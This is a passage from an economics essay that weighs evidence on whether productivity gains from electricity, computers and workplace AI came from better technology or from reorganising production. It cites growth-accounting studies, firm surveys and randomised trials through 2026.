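If electricity caused the American productivity jump, other countries should have had one as they electrified. David and Wright found a similar pattern in Britain, where total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Growth was faster after 1929 than before. This fits the timing of cheap electricity, since Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933.

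Real hourly wages also jumped in Britain, but growth in output per hour sped up by less than 2 percentage points. Higher wages and electricity were evidently not enough to produce growth on the American scale. David and Wright suggest that American manufacturers also benefited from the spread of high schools, whose graduates could more easily keep learning new routines.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, compared four countries and at first reached a favourable verdict.

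| | Growth in manufacturing labour productivity | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3% a year (1889–1906) | 2.2% a year (1906–1929) |
| Britain | 1.3% (1870–1913) | 2.5% (1929–1937) |
| Japan | 0.9% (1896–1927) | 3.1% (1927–1938) |
| Germany | 2.7% (1902–1913) | 2.8% (1925–1938) |

The other countries were 10–15 years behind the United States in using electricity, and growth in Britain and Japan also sped up later. Germany did not fit this pattern, and Ristuccia and Solomou thought that war, hyperinflation and the Depression might have hidden the effect there. That is plausible, but the German figures still do not support the theory.

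They also dated the lasting American acceleration to 1906–1924, using a statistical method to separate long-term growth from booms and slumps. If they are right, the acceleration began when motors supplied less than a quarter of factory power, so the lag was shorter than David and Wright's account implies. But the date depends on the method. In Devine's figures, output per hour grew no faster in the decade to 1919 than in the two decades before it.

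Twelve years later, Ristuccia and Solomou reached a much less favourable verdict. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014) added France and found no general productivity boost from electricity across the five countries. It also examined 108 British industries in 1930 and 1935, and found that the link between electricity use and labour productivity was moderate at best and weak on many measures.

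This is the strongest statistical evidence against the view that any country could expect a large effect from electrification. It is less informative about how electricity raised productivity where it did. The British comparison covers only five years, during the Depression. Electricity use per worker is also a poor guide to how a factory had arranged its machines. A workshop full of small motors may have reorganised much more thoroughly than a plant with an electric furnace, yet use far less power. We would therefore expect a weak link whether the gains depended on reorganisation or electricity did little for productivity.

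### What cheaper power contributed

Electricity first became competitive with steam in small workshops. According to an 1891 lecture cited in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, steam engines of 5–10 horsepower burned 7–10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while engines of 500–1,000 horsepower could burn as little as 1.5 pounds. Electricity let a small workshop use power from a large, efficient engine elsewhere. The workshop could buy five horsepower for the daily wage of the man who would have tended its own engine. Large factories already had efficient engines, so many had less reason to switch.

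In 1891, the typical charge for running motors was about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ristuccia and Solomou calculate that American manufacturers paid an average of 1.27 cents in 1929 and 1.02 cents in 1937. The comparison is rough because the 1891 figure is not an average for all manufacturers. Most other prices were higher in 1929 than in 1891, so the real price of electricity fell even further. British manufacturers paid about 1.65 cents in 1935, roughly 50% more than American ones, and American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for most of the interwar period.

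These prices support the performance reading's explanation for the delay. Utilities spent much of the time between the first factory motors and the productivity jump of the 1920s making electricity cheap and widely available. The early gains near hydroelectric plants suggest that many other factories would have benefited sooner if utilities had done this twenty years earlier.

The prices don't support the stronger claim that cheaper power alone could have delivered most of the gains. A factory that bought cheap electricity but kept its shafts and belts could save only part of its power costs, which were already small. Some factories kept this arrangement for a long time, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

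## What computers show

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years, but productivity growth had slowed sharply. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that output per hour grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% a year after that. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% a year to 0.2%.

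Growth finally sped up after 1995 but had slowed again by about 2005. Cheaper computer chips explain much of the timing. Studies of individual firms show that the same computers were worth far more to some firms than others.

### Explanations for the missing gains

One explanation was that computers were not really everywhere. Only about one in four American workers used one in mid-1987, according to The New York Review of Books, and computers made up around 2% or less of the capital stock. In 1994 the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that computers added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Even when they assumed unusually high returns on computers, the figure rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points.

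This explains why computers added little to growth, but something else must have caused the slowdown, and growth might have been even lower without computers. Jones raises the similar possibility that electricity, engines and the internet kept American growth at 2% a year when it would otherwise have fallen.

A second explanation was that statisticians were missing the gains. More than 70% of private computer investment went into trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hard to measure. For example, a cash-machine transaction cost a bank about half as much as one with a human teller, but customers made about twice as many, so the bank saved little. Customers gained convenience, but banks usually didn't charge for it and the statistics left it out.

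National productivity figures can also miss gains from reorganisation. Triplett describes a toy company that uses computers and cheap telecommunications to move its manufacturing to Asia and its billing to the Bahamas, leaving only a head office in the United States. The company becomes much more profitable, but some of the gain may appear in other countries' productivity figures. There is also no good measure of a head office's output.

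Triplett doubted that poor measurement could explain the productivity slowdown, because growth fell abruptly after 1973 and any increase in measurement error must have been gradual. The many new products did not prove that growth was really fast, either. The average American grocery shop stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Shops added more products after 1972 than between 1948 and 1972, but their range only about doubled, after growing about fourfold in the earlier period.

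The third explanation was delay. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that computers, like electricity, needed new skills, organisations, laws and habits that would take decades to develop. Firms would also waste money on failed ideas. Triplett cites a 1998 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before finishing them.

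Triplett thought electricity was a poor comparison for computers, because the price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years and the price of electricity did not fall in a similar way. Cheap computers soon replaced mechanical calculators, whereas water-powered mills stayed in use long after electricity arrived. At first, people often used computers to do the same calculations faster. Some early statistics programs copied shortcuts designed for mechanical calculators, which made results wrong in the first or second significant digit.

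Triplett's objection is convincing about equipment but less so about organisations, because a firm can replace its calculators in a day and still take years to change how its offices work.

### Cheaper chips and faster growth

*Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (Jorgenson, 2001) traces the acceleration after 1995 to computer chips. Memory chip prices fell by a factor of more than 27,000 between 1974 and 1996. Chip prices began falling faster in 1994 and 1995, when growing competition led chipmakers to introduce a new generation every two years instead of every three. Computer prices also began falling faster, but the change was smaller because chips made up less than half of a computer's cost.

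These prices allow for changes in quality. Statisticians estimate how prices depend on features such as speed and memory, then work out what a machine with fixed features would cost each year. Suppose a firm pays $2,000 for a computer one year and $2,000 for one twice as powerful the next. If twice the power would have cost twice as much in the first year, the adjusted price has halved.

The adjusted price affects the growth figures in two ways. The buyer's $2,000 now adds twice as much computing equipment to the capital stock. The computer maker has also produced twice as much computing, so if it used the same labour and equipment as before, its productivity has doubled.

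A common objection is that people use more powerful computers to type the same letters at the same speed. Triplett replied that the buyer has still paid for the extra computing power and received it, even though the typist is often the "weak link" that limits the speed.

*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimated how much growth came from using information technology (IT), defined as computer hardware, software and communications equipment. It weighted the growth of each type by its share of income, as Crafts did for steam engines.

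Nobody can observe that share directly, so Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers, after subtracting their loss of value, earned the same return as other investments. For a personal computer in 1997, they added a 4% return, 30% for depreciation and 34% for falling computer prices, for a total of 68%. A $1,000 computer therefore had to bring in $680 a year to be as good an investment as a building.

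By this method, hardware earned 1.8% of business income in 1996–99. The amount of hardware grew 36% a year, so hardware added about 0.6 percentage points to annual output growth, up from about 0.2 points in 1991–95.

The next table shows why output per hour grew about 1 percentage point a year faster in 1996–99 than in 1991–95.

| Source of the acceleration | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.46 |
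| Productivity in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Productivity in making other chips | 0.11 |
| Productivity in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| Other capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Changes in the make-up of the workforce | −0.13 |
| **Total** | **1.05** |

The parts don't quite add up to the total because of rounding. The first two rows account for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Jorgenson similarly found that increased capital had raised economic growth by nearly a percentage point since 1995, and that IT accounted for more than half of that. The industries that make IT accounted for about half of the rise in productivity growth.

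Most of this fits the performance reading, because manufacturers made computers more efficiently and other firms bought more of them as they became cheaper. But the estimates depend heavily on assumptions. For 1996–98, Oliner and Sichel put hardware's contribution to growth at 0.58 percentage points a year, while Jorgenson and Stiroh put it at 0.36 and Karl Whelan at 0.82. Whelan's figure was higher partly because he treated most old computers as fully productive until firms discarded them.

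Michael Kiley estimated that computers reduced economic growth by 0.27 percentage points a year in 1985–98. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work, and that during an investment boom the lost output exceeds what existing computers add. Oliner and Sichel thought this exaggerated the temporary losses, because even mature computer systems need continual support.

Inferring chipmakers' productivity from their prices is also risky, because prices can fall when firms accept lower profits. Oliner and Sichel pointed out that Intel's profit margin rose from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99. But *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) cites later research that found chipmakers' mark-ups narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so some of the apparent jump in productivity was a fall in margins.

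The biggest limitation of growth accounting is that it assumes computers earn a normal return instead of measuring what they contribute. If every computer bought in the late 1990s had been useless, the method would still attribute 0.6 points of growth to hardware and would show correspondingly lower total factor productivity. If computers earned far more than other investments, the extra would appear as total factor productivity. Researchers had to look at individual firms to find out what computers contributed.

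### The same computers in different firms

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared growth in computer capital with growth in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. When they measured growth over one year, computers contributed about as much as a normal return on their cost would imply. The contribution was up to five times as large when they measured growth over five to seven years.

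Suppose computers account for 1% of a firm's costs and the firm adds 20% to its stock of computers each year. This would raise output by 0.2% a year with a normal return, and by 1% with five times that return.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were making other slow and expensive changes as they invested in computers, such as redesigning their processes. The larger figure includes the benefits of those changes, so it doesn't mean that computers alone were five times as profitable as other investments. Errors in the data may also explain part of the pattern, because they distort one-year comparisons more than seven-year ones. Firms that were improving for other reasons may also have bought more computers.

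Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for these changes more directly in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They surveyed about 300 large American firms in the mid-1990s, asking, for instance, whether employees worked in self-managing teams and chose their own methods. Firms with more computers tended to decentralise work more and employ better-educated staff. Computers were associated with higher productivity where work was decentralised.

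In an earlier summary of this research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms with both computers and decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that invested in computers without changing how people worked could do worse than firms that did neither. These firms resemble the retailer in the model, whose AI improved its recommendations but left it with the wrong items in stock.

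The survey recorded how each firm organised its work only once, so it couldn't show whether a firm became more productive after decentralising. Good managers may simply have been more likely to buy computers, delegate decisions and run productive firms.

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) comes closer to separating the effect of computers from that of management. Productivity growth accelerated after 1995 in the United States but not in Europe, although European firms could buy the same computers. Bloom and colleagues found that American-owned workplaces in Britain got more output from their IT than workplaces owned by other multinationals. This advantage was concentrated in the industries behind the American acceleration, such as retail and wholesale trade.

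Bloom and colleagues examined takeovers to check whether American companies had simply bought the workplaces that were already best at using computers. Workplaces that American multinationals took over became more productive in their use of IT afterwards, while those that other multinationals took over did not. Using a separate survey of managers in several European countries, they attributed most of the American advantage to stricter "people management", which covers hiring, promotion, rewards and dealing with poor performance.

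This is strong evidence against the view that the price and power of computers determine how much a firm gains from them. It is less direct evidence that the gains come from reorganising work, because managing people well is different from reorganising what they do. A manager who can easily move and reward staff can probably reorganise an office sooner, but the study didn't measure how long reorganisation took.

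### Were the gains outside the computer industry real?

Robert Gordon, a sceptic about the "new economy" of the 1990s, estimated in 1999 that growth in output per hour had seen a lasting increase of 0.3 percentage points a year, all of it from making computers. His estimate excludes the effect of changes in how statisticians measured prices. It also excludes the temporary rise in output per hour that occurs in a boom, when firms get more work out of their existing staff.

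A small industry can have a large effect on overall productivity growth if its own productivity grows fast enough. In Gordon's figures, computer manufacturing made up 0.9% of business output in the period before the end of 1995, and its output per hour grew 25.1% a year. After that, its share was 1.5% and its output per hour grew 35.1% a year. Multiplying each growth rate by the industry's share gives contributions of about 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points a year to business productivity growth, a rise of 0.3 points.

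Better data from a revision of the national accounts weakened Gordon's conclusion. His estimate of the lasting acceleration rose to about 0.5 points, which left 0.2 points for the rest of business.

In *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002), Stiroh found that the industries that used the most IT had significantly larger productivity gains in the late 1990s than other industries. A general boom would not obviously produce this pattern. Industries that neither made IT nor used much of it made no net contribution to the acceleration in productivity growth.

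Online selling, one obvious kind of reorganisation, was still too small to matter in 1999. Oliner and Sichel took a high estimate of American online sales that year, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online reduced costs by 10%. That implied a saving of $15 billion, or about 0.2% of business output.

Jorgenson (2007), in *The Emergence of the New Economy*, pointed out that the faster growth survived the dot-com crash and the recession of 2001, which suggests that the gains did not come from a temporary boom. Oliner and colleagues found that output per hour grew even faster after 2000, although IT contributed less to that growth.

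| Percentage points a year | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Total factor productivity in making IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Other sources | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| **Growth in output per hour** | **1.47** | **2.51** | **2.86** |

The table appears at first to support the reorganisation reading. Firms bought huge amounts of IT in the late 1990s, and the rest of business became more productive a few years later, which is about the delay Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study would suggest.

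The figures for individual industries fit this explanation less well. IT capital was linked to changes in industries' productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000. Instead, the industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years. This supports another of Gordon's suggestions, that firms under financial pressure had cut staff and other costs. Some may have done so by reorganising around computers they already owned, but this sort of cost cutting can't raise growth for long.

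Oliner and colleagues also estimated growth after counting some intangible capital as investment, including better business processes such as Wal-Mart's computerised supply chain and Dell's system of building computers to order. This made growth look stronger in the late 1990s and weaker after 2000, because firms had apparently invested heavily in intangibles during the IT boom and much less afterwards. But Oliner and colleagues inferred this investment mainly from IT spending, so their estimate is not independent evidence of when firms reorganised.

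Evidence from manufacturing provides less support for large gains from using computers. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) compared American manufacturing industries that invested heavily in computers with those that invested less, leaving out industries that make computers. On some measures, labour productivity grew faster in the computer-intensive industries, but not after the late 1990s. Even where productivity grew faster, these industries' output fell relative to the rest of manufacturing, and their employment fell even more.

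If an industry's output falls by 10% and its workforce by 20%, output per worker rises by 12.5%. But we would usually expect an industry to lower its prices and sell more if computers had made it more efficient. The result casts doubt on large gains from computers in manufacturing, but it provides little evidence about shops, banks and other services, which had most of the computers.

### Why growth slowed again after 2004

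*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) reports that growth in output per hour fell from 3.06% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.56% in 2004–12, the same rate as in 1974–95. The contribution to this growth from making and using IT fell from 1.50 to 0.64 percentage points. Total factor productivity growth in the rest of business fell from 0.90 points to almost nothing.

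Changes in chip prices support the view that the gains came from better performance. Byrne and colleagues calculate that chip prices fell relative to other prices by about 26% a year in 1974–95, 43% a year in 1996–2004 and 26% a year in 2005–12. Productivity growth was fastest in the middle period, when chip prices fell fastest. However, they suspect that the official price index missed much of the recent improvement in microprocessors. If chip technology kept improving as fast as they believe, slower technical progress explains less of the later slowdown in productivity growth.

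American productivity growth slowed partly because factories making computers, communications equipment and chips moved abroad. These products' share of American business output fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. American firms could still buy imported computers, but productivity gains in foreign factories did not count towards American productivity.

Neither cheaper chips nor foreign factories directly explain the drop in total factor productivity growth elsewhere. The slowdown started before the 2008 financial crisis, which probably made it worse. Gordon argued that the IT revolution was mostly over, and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the easiest innovations of all kinds had run out.

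A successful reorganisation could also produce this pattern. Suppose a retailer spends nine years introducing a new supply chain that raises its output per hour by 9%. Its productivity growth is about 1 percentage point a year higher during those years and then returns to normal, but the retailer keeps the whole 9%. Slower growth after 2004 therefore doesn't mean firms lost their gains from computers.

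Byrne and colleagues suggested that growth might only be pausing between the personal computer era and the mobile era. They expected output per hour to grow about 1.8% a year and thought 2.5% was possible. In *Will history repeat itself?*, Syverson (2013) found that a similar slowdown during electrification was followed by another acceleration, though a single precedent is weak evidence for a forecast.

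### Why computers remained a small part of the economy

Computers improved enormously but never came to dominate spending. The National Academies pointed out that the food industry's output, in dollars, would far exceed that of the information economy. In Byrne and colleagues' figures, computer hardware earned about 1.0% of business income in 1974–95, 1.5% in 1996–2004 and 1.1% in 2005–12.

Software's share rose from 1.0% to 3.8% between the first and last of these periods. Software prices fell only 2–3% a year relative to other prices after 1995, much more slowly than hardware prices. As computing power became cheap, more of the income from IT went to software, the part that was improving slowly.

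People also started using computers for less valuable things. As a student, Triplett had to wait to use the university's computer because computing time was expensive. By 1998 Triplett had a desktop computer that sat idle most of the time. If computing power grows a thousandfold but people use most of it for small conveniences, its total value grows far less than a thousandfold.

When computing gets cheaper, a firm that does only the same calculations as before can save no more than it was spending on them. If computing makes up 1% of the firm's costs and its price falls two-thousandfold, the firm saves almost the whole 1%. Any larger gain has to come from new uses of computing.

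If the firm instead finds enough new uses to keep spending 1% of its costs on computing, each halving of the price reduces the cost of its product by about 0.7%. A two-thousandfold fall in price is about eleven halvings, which reduce the product's cost by about 7%. All of this saving requires cheaper computers, and about six-sevenths of it also requires finding new uses.

Some new uses of computers require little reorganisation, such as giving more clerks a spreadsheet. Others require a business to change how it works, as Wal-Mart did with its supply chain. Some firms found these uses much sooner than others with the same computers, which better performance doesn't explain. But reorganisation doesn't explain why so many of the uses became worthwhile when they did. In 1965, tracking every item in a supermarket by computer would have been far too expensive, however well the managers had organised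 the shop.

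## What happens in workplaces that adopt AI

Economists studied the effects of computers mostly by comparing firms that had already bought them. With AI, they have also run experiments that randomly select who gets the technology or who learns to reorganise around it. These experiments show that AI can bring gains without changes to the surrounding work. In one trial, start-ups also gained a great deal from learning how other firms had reorganised. But change can go badly, as it did in many older American factories.

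### Early trials in existing jobs

Researchers began by adding an AI tool to an existing job and measuring how much more people got done. Most of these studies used pre-2025 systems far weaker than today's, so the exact size of the effects is now mainly of historical interest.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites Noy and Zhang's (2023) finding that ChatGPT saved professionals a lot of time on writing, especially the less skilled ones. Baily and colleagues report that writers also spent less of their time on drafting and more on ideas and editing.

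Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant. Agents became 14–15% more productive on average, and novices 34%. According to AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises AI research, the assistant passed on the best agents' knowledge to weaker ones.

Novices also gained the most in programming. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster than those without it. A later trial randomly gave AI tools to some of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those given the tools produced 26% more on average, but senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

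*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial in which skilled workers gained most from working with a chatbot. The company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without the chatbot. The chatbot and the agent handled different stages of the work, so who gains may depend on how a firm divides a job between AI and people.

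*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured sales instead of performance on individual tasks. In 2023 and 2024, an online retail platform added AI to seven existing activities, such as advertising and customer service, and tested the changes on millions of users and products. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much AI improved on what the company already did.

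These results support the view that AI's gains come from better performance rather than reorganised production, because people gained from AI while their jobs stayed much the same. They don't show how much more a whole firm produces, since other tasks may limit its output.

### Newer tools changed a result

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks with AI, although they thought they had worked faster. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the study. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

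METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

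An 18% cut in time means 22% more work per hour. In the first experiment, developers got 16% less done per hour with AI. The newer results are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

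Suppose a developer has three tasks, which take 10, 10 and 20 hours without AI and 9, 9 and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the first two tasks to the experiment, the measured saving is 10%.

This change favours the performance reading, because the tools improved and nobody had reorganised the projects. But the developers may also have become better at using AI, and some had begun to reorganise their own work in a small way, by working on a second task while an agent did the first.

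Programmers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI had raised the value of their work, and the typical answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

The bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found in code review also appears in data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026). By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review times, bugs and incidents had all risen several times as much as their output had.

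### American factories before ChatGPT

A programmer can try an AI agent in an afternoon. In a factory, AI may affect machines, schedules and stocks that all depend on one another. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the US Census Bureau to find out what happens there. They used two sets of data:

- a compulsory survey of plant managers in 2021, covering about 28,500 plants
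- records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, with their later growth up to 2021.

These factories used AI for tasks such as inspecting products by camera, predicting when machines would need maintenance and forecasting sales. About 23% of American factories used some form of AI by 2021. McElheran and colleagues combined the managers' answers into an index and reported the effect of raising it by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much factories differ.

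Plants with that much more AI had 1.3% lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. To test whether AI was the cause, McElheran and colleagues looked for a factor that affected productivity only through AI use. They chose whether the manager reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI.

Plants that did not report this barrier used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI caused the whole difference, scaling it up to a full standard deviation of AI use gives a fall of about 54% in output per worker (the fall of 0.064 in its logarithm, divided by 0.083, is 0.77). The same method gives a 44% fall in total factor productivity.

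The 44% estimate is a poor guide to the average plant. It describes only the plants where expertise determined whether they used AI, about 3% of the sample. These plants had digitised less of their information than most. The standard error also implies a range from about 13% to 65%.

The method is also open to doubt. Each manager apparently named only one barrier, since the shares naming each add up to about 100%. Most of those who did not name expertise named cost or said they could not find a use for AI, and plants that are short of money may be less productive for other reasons. However, McElheran and colleagues also looked at single-plant firms and at workshops that make small batches to order, where expertise made no clear difference to AI use. It made no clear difference to productivity in these groups either, which makes the objection less serious.

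Comparing each firm's own productivity in 2012 and 2017 gave a much smaller loss, about 2%. Among firms that survived until 2021, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Using one standard deviation more AI was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in sales and 0.3% more in sales per worker. So by 2021 the average firm had apparently regained only a small part of its lost productivity, even though these figures exclude firms that closed.

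These averages hide large differences by age. McElheran and colleagues' equations imply roughly the following effects of one standard deviation more AI.

| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–17 | Growth in sales per worker, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4% | 0% |

On these figures, young firms had no dip at all, and the oldest had not begun to recover.

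In the plant data, the loss in total factor productivity came from plants at least 25 years old. Adopting AI led these plants to drop useful management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices explains roughly half of the old plants' loss. Losses were smaller in firms expanding into new markets. AI in one plant also seemed to raise productivity in the same firm's other plants, so a large firm may have lost less than its individual plants did.

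The study mostly supports the view that gains from AI come from reorganising production. Adding AI disrupted production, and the firms with the least to change gained first. But the study doesn't show that better-organised work caused the later growth. The old plants did change how they worked, and this apparently made them less productive. More capable AI might also cause less disruption, since it could need less trial and error on the production line.

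### Teaching start-ups to reorganise

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomised trial of reorganisation with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every firm received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to use them (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). About half also studied how other companies had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI. The rest attended workshops on general business skills.

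The firms that studied reorganisation found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted to hire no more people than the other firms did, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment. One field-services company turned its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection into a sequence of AI modules.

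Most of the gain in revenue came from the top tenth of firms. For example, suppose there are two groups of ten firms, and nine firms in each group earn $1,000. If the tenth firm earns $11,000 in the first group and $29,000 in the second, the second group has 1.9 times the revenue ($38,000 against $20,000), even though the other nine firms earn the same in both groups.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their plans for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* in advance. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of each firm's progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months later. Revenue was one of many secondary outcomes, so a striking result for it is more likely to be partly luck.

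The trial supports the view that gains come from reorganising production, because both groups had the same AI and one gained much more from it. However, some of the new uses may have been simple additions to existing work. The gains also appeared within months, which is evidence against a long wait, at least for start-ups. An established insurer could read the same case studies, but it might take longer to benefit because it has far more to change.

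### Pay and hours in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 ordinary workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development.

| | Employer does nothing about AI | Employer encourages AI, provides a chatbot and trains staff |
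|---|---|---|
| Workers who have used a chatbot at work | 41% | 93% |
| Workers who use one daily | 7% | 28% |

Encouragement alone raised daily use to 18%, so some useful changes cost employers very little. In workplaces that did all three, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

Chatbots also gave some workers entirely new tasks. This happened to about 8% of users whose employers had taken no action, and about 17% of those whose employers had. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure that people used it properly. Some of the new work fell on people who did not use AI themselves. Chatbots created extra work for one in ten teachers who had never used one, mostly in dealing with pupils' use of AI.

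Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how pay and hours had changed for users and non-users since ChatGPT's release. They found no average effect on either by December 2024, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and of workplaces that had invested in chatbots and training.

AI could still have raised productivity despite these results. If a worker gets 4% more done and the employer passes on a quarter of that gain, pay rises by 1%, which is too small for the study to rule out. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work, so output could rise while hours stayed the same.

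Workers used chatbots more in supportive workplaces, which fits the view that gains come from reorganising production, but neither good chatbots nor employers' efforts had visibly changed pay after two years. The data also end before AI agents became common, so the study is stronger evidence against a sudden effect from early chatbots than against one from current AI.

### What companies say about profits

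In McKinsey's latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and tax), about the same share as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share whose organisations were using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

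The 37% is a share of the 1,719 people who answered the survey in May and June 2026, though it is often described as a share of companies. Respondents judged the effect themselves, and many were not senior executives. The wording also matters. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey report in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no "tangible" effect on profits.

Profits are also an imperfect guide to productivity. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 5% and competition forces them to cut prices by the same amount, customers gain but profits may not rise. Even so, AI improved greatly during the year, and on a simple version of the performance reading we would expect more firms to report a benefit.

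Tinkoff and colleagues also examined 92 "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents.

Of the roughly 425 respondents whose organisations had redesigned workflows, about 68 (16%) were high performers, compared with roughly 2% of those whose organisations had not. This seems to favour the reorganisation reading strongly, but most redesigns had not led to large reported gains.

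High performers also spent more on AI and had more committed leaders, so the survey can't show which of these caused their better results. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

### Firms built around AI

New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares start-ups organised this way with others of the same age in the same industry. Managers and entry-level workers made up a smaller share of staff at the AI firms, which also had more engineers and fewer levels of seniority.

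AI-native firms also had fewer staff than other firms, although investors valued them about as highly. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that they had 25% fewer staff among nearly 2,900 companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, but only 12% fewer in a broader sample. If valuations were equal, value per employee would be 33% higher in the first sample and 14% higher in the second.

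A valuation reflects what investors hope a firm will earn, and investors have been enthusiastic about AI. The AI-native startups also differed in their staff, tending to hire senior people from elite universities, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. The comparison fits the view that firms gain from reorganising production, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the way the firms are organised.

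Other evidence shows start-ups changing quickly. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that the start-ups whose work was most exposed to ChatGPT cut staff within two quarters of its release. They also became more productive and grew faster. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that industries more exposed to generative AI had 20% more new start-ups than less exposed ones, and that a growing share of these start-ups offered new AI products. Both studies measure which work AI could affect rather than how firms used it, so their results are consistent with gains from either better performance or reorganising production. They suggest that new firms could bring gains sooner than established firms could reorganise.

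### Separating better AI from better management

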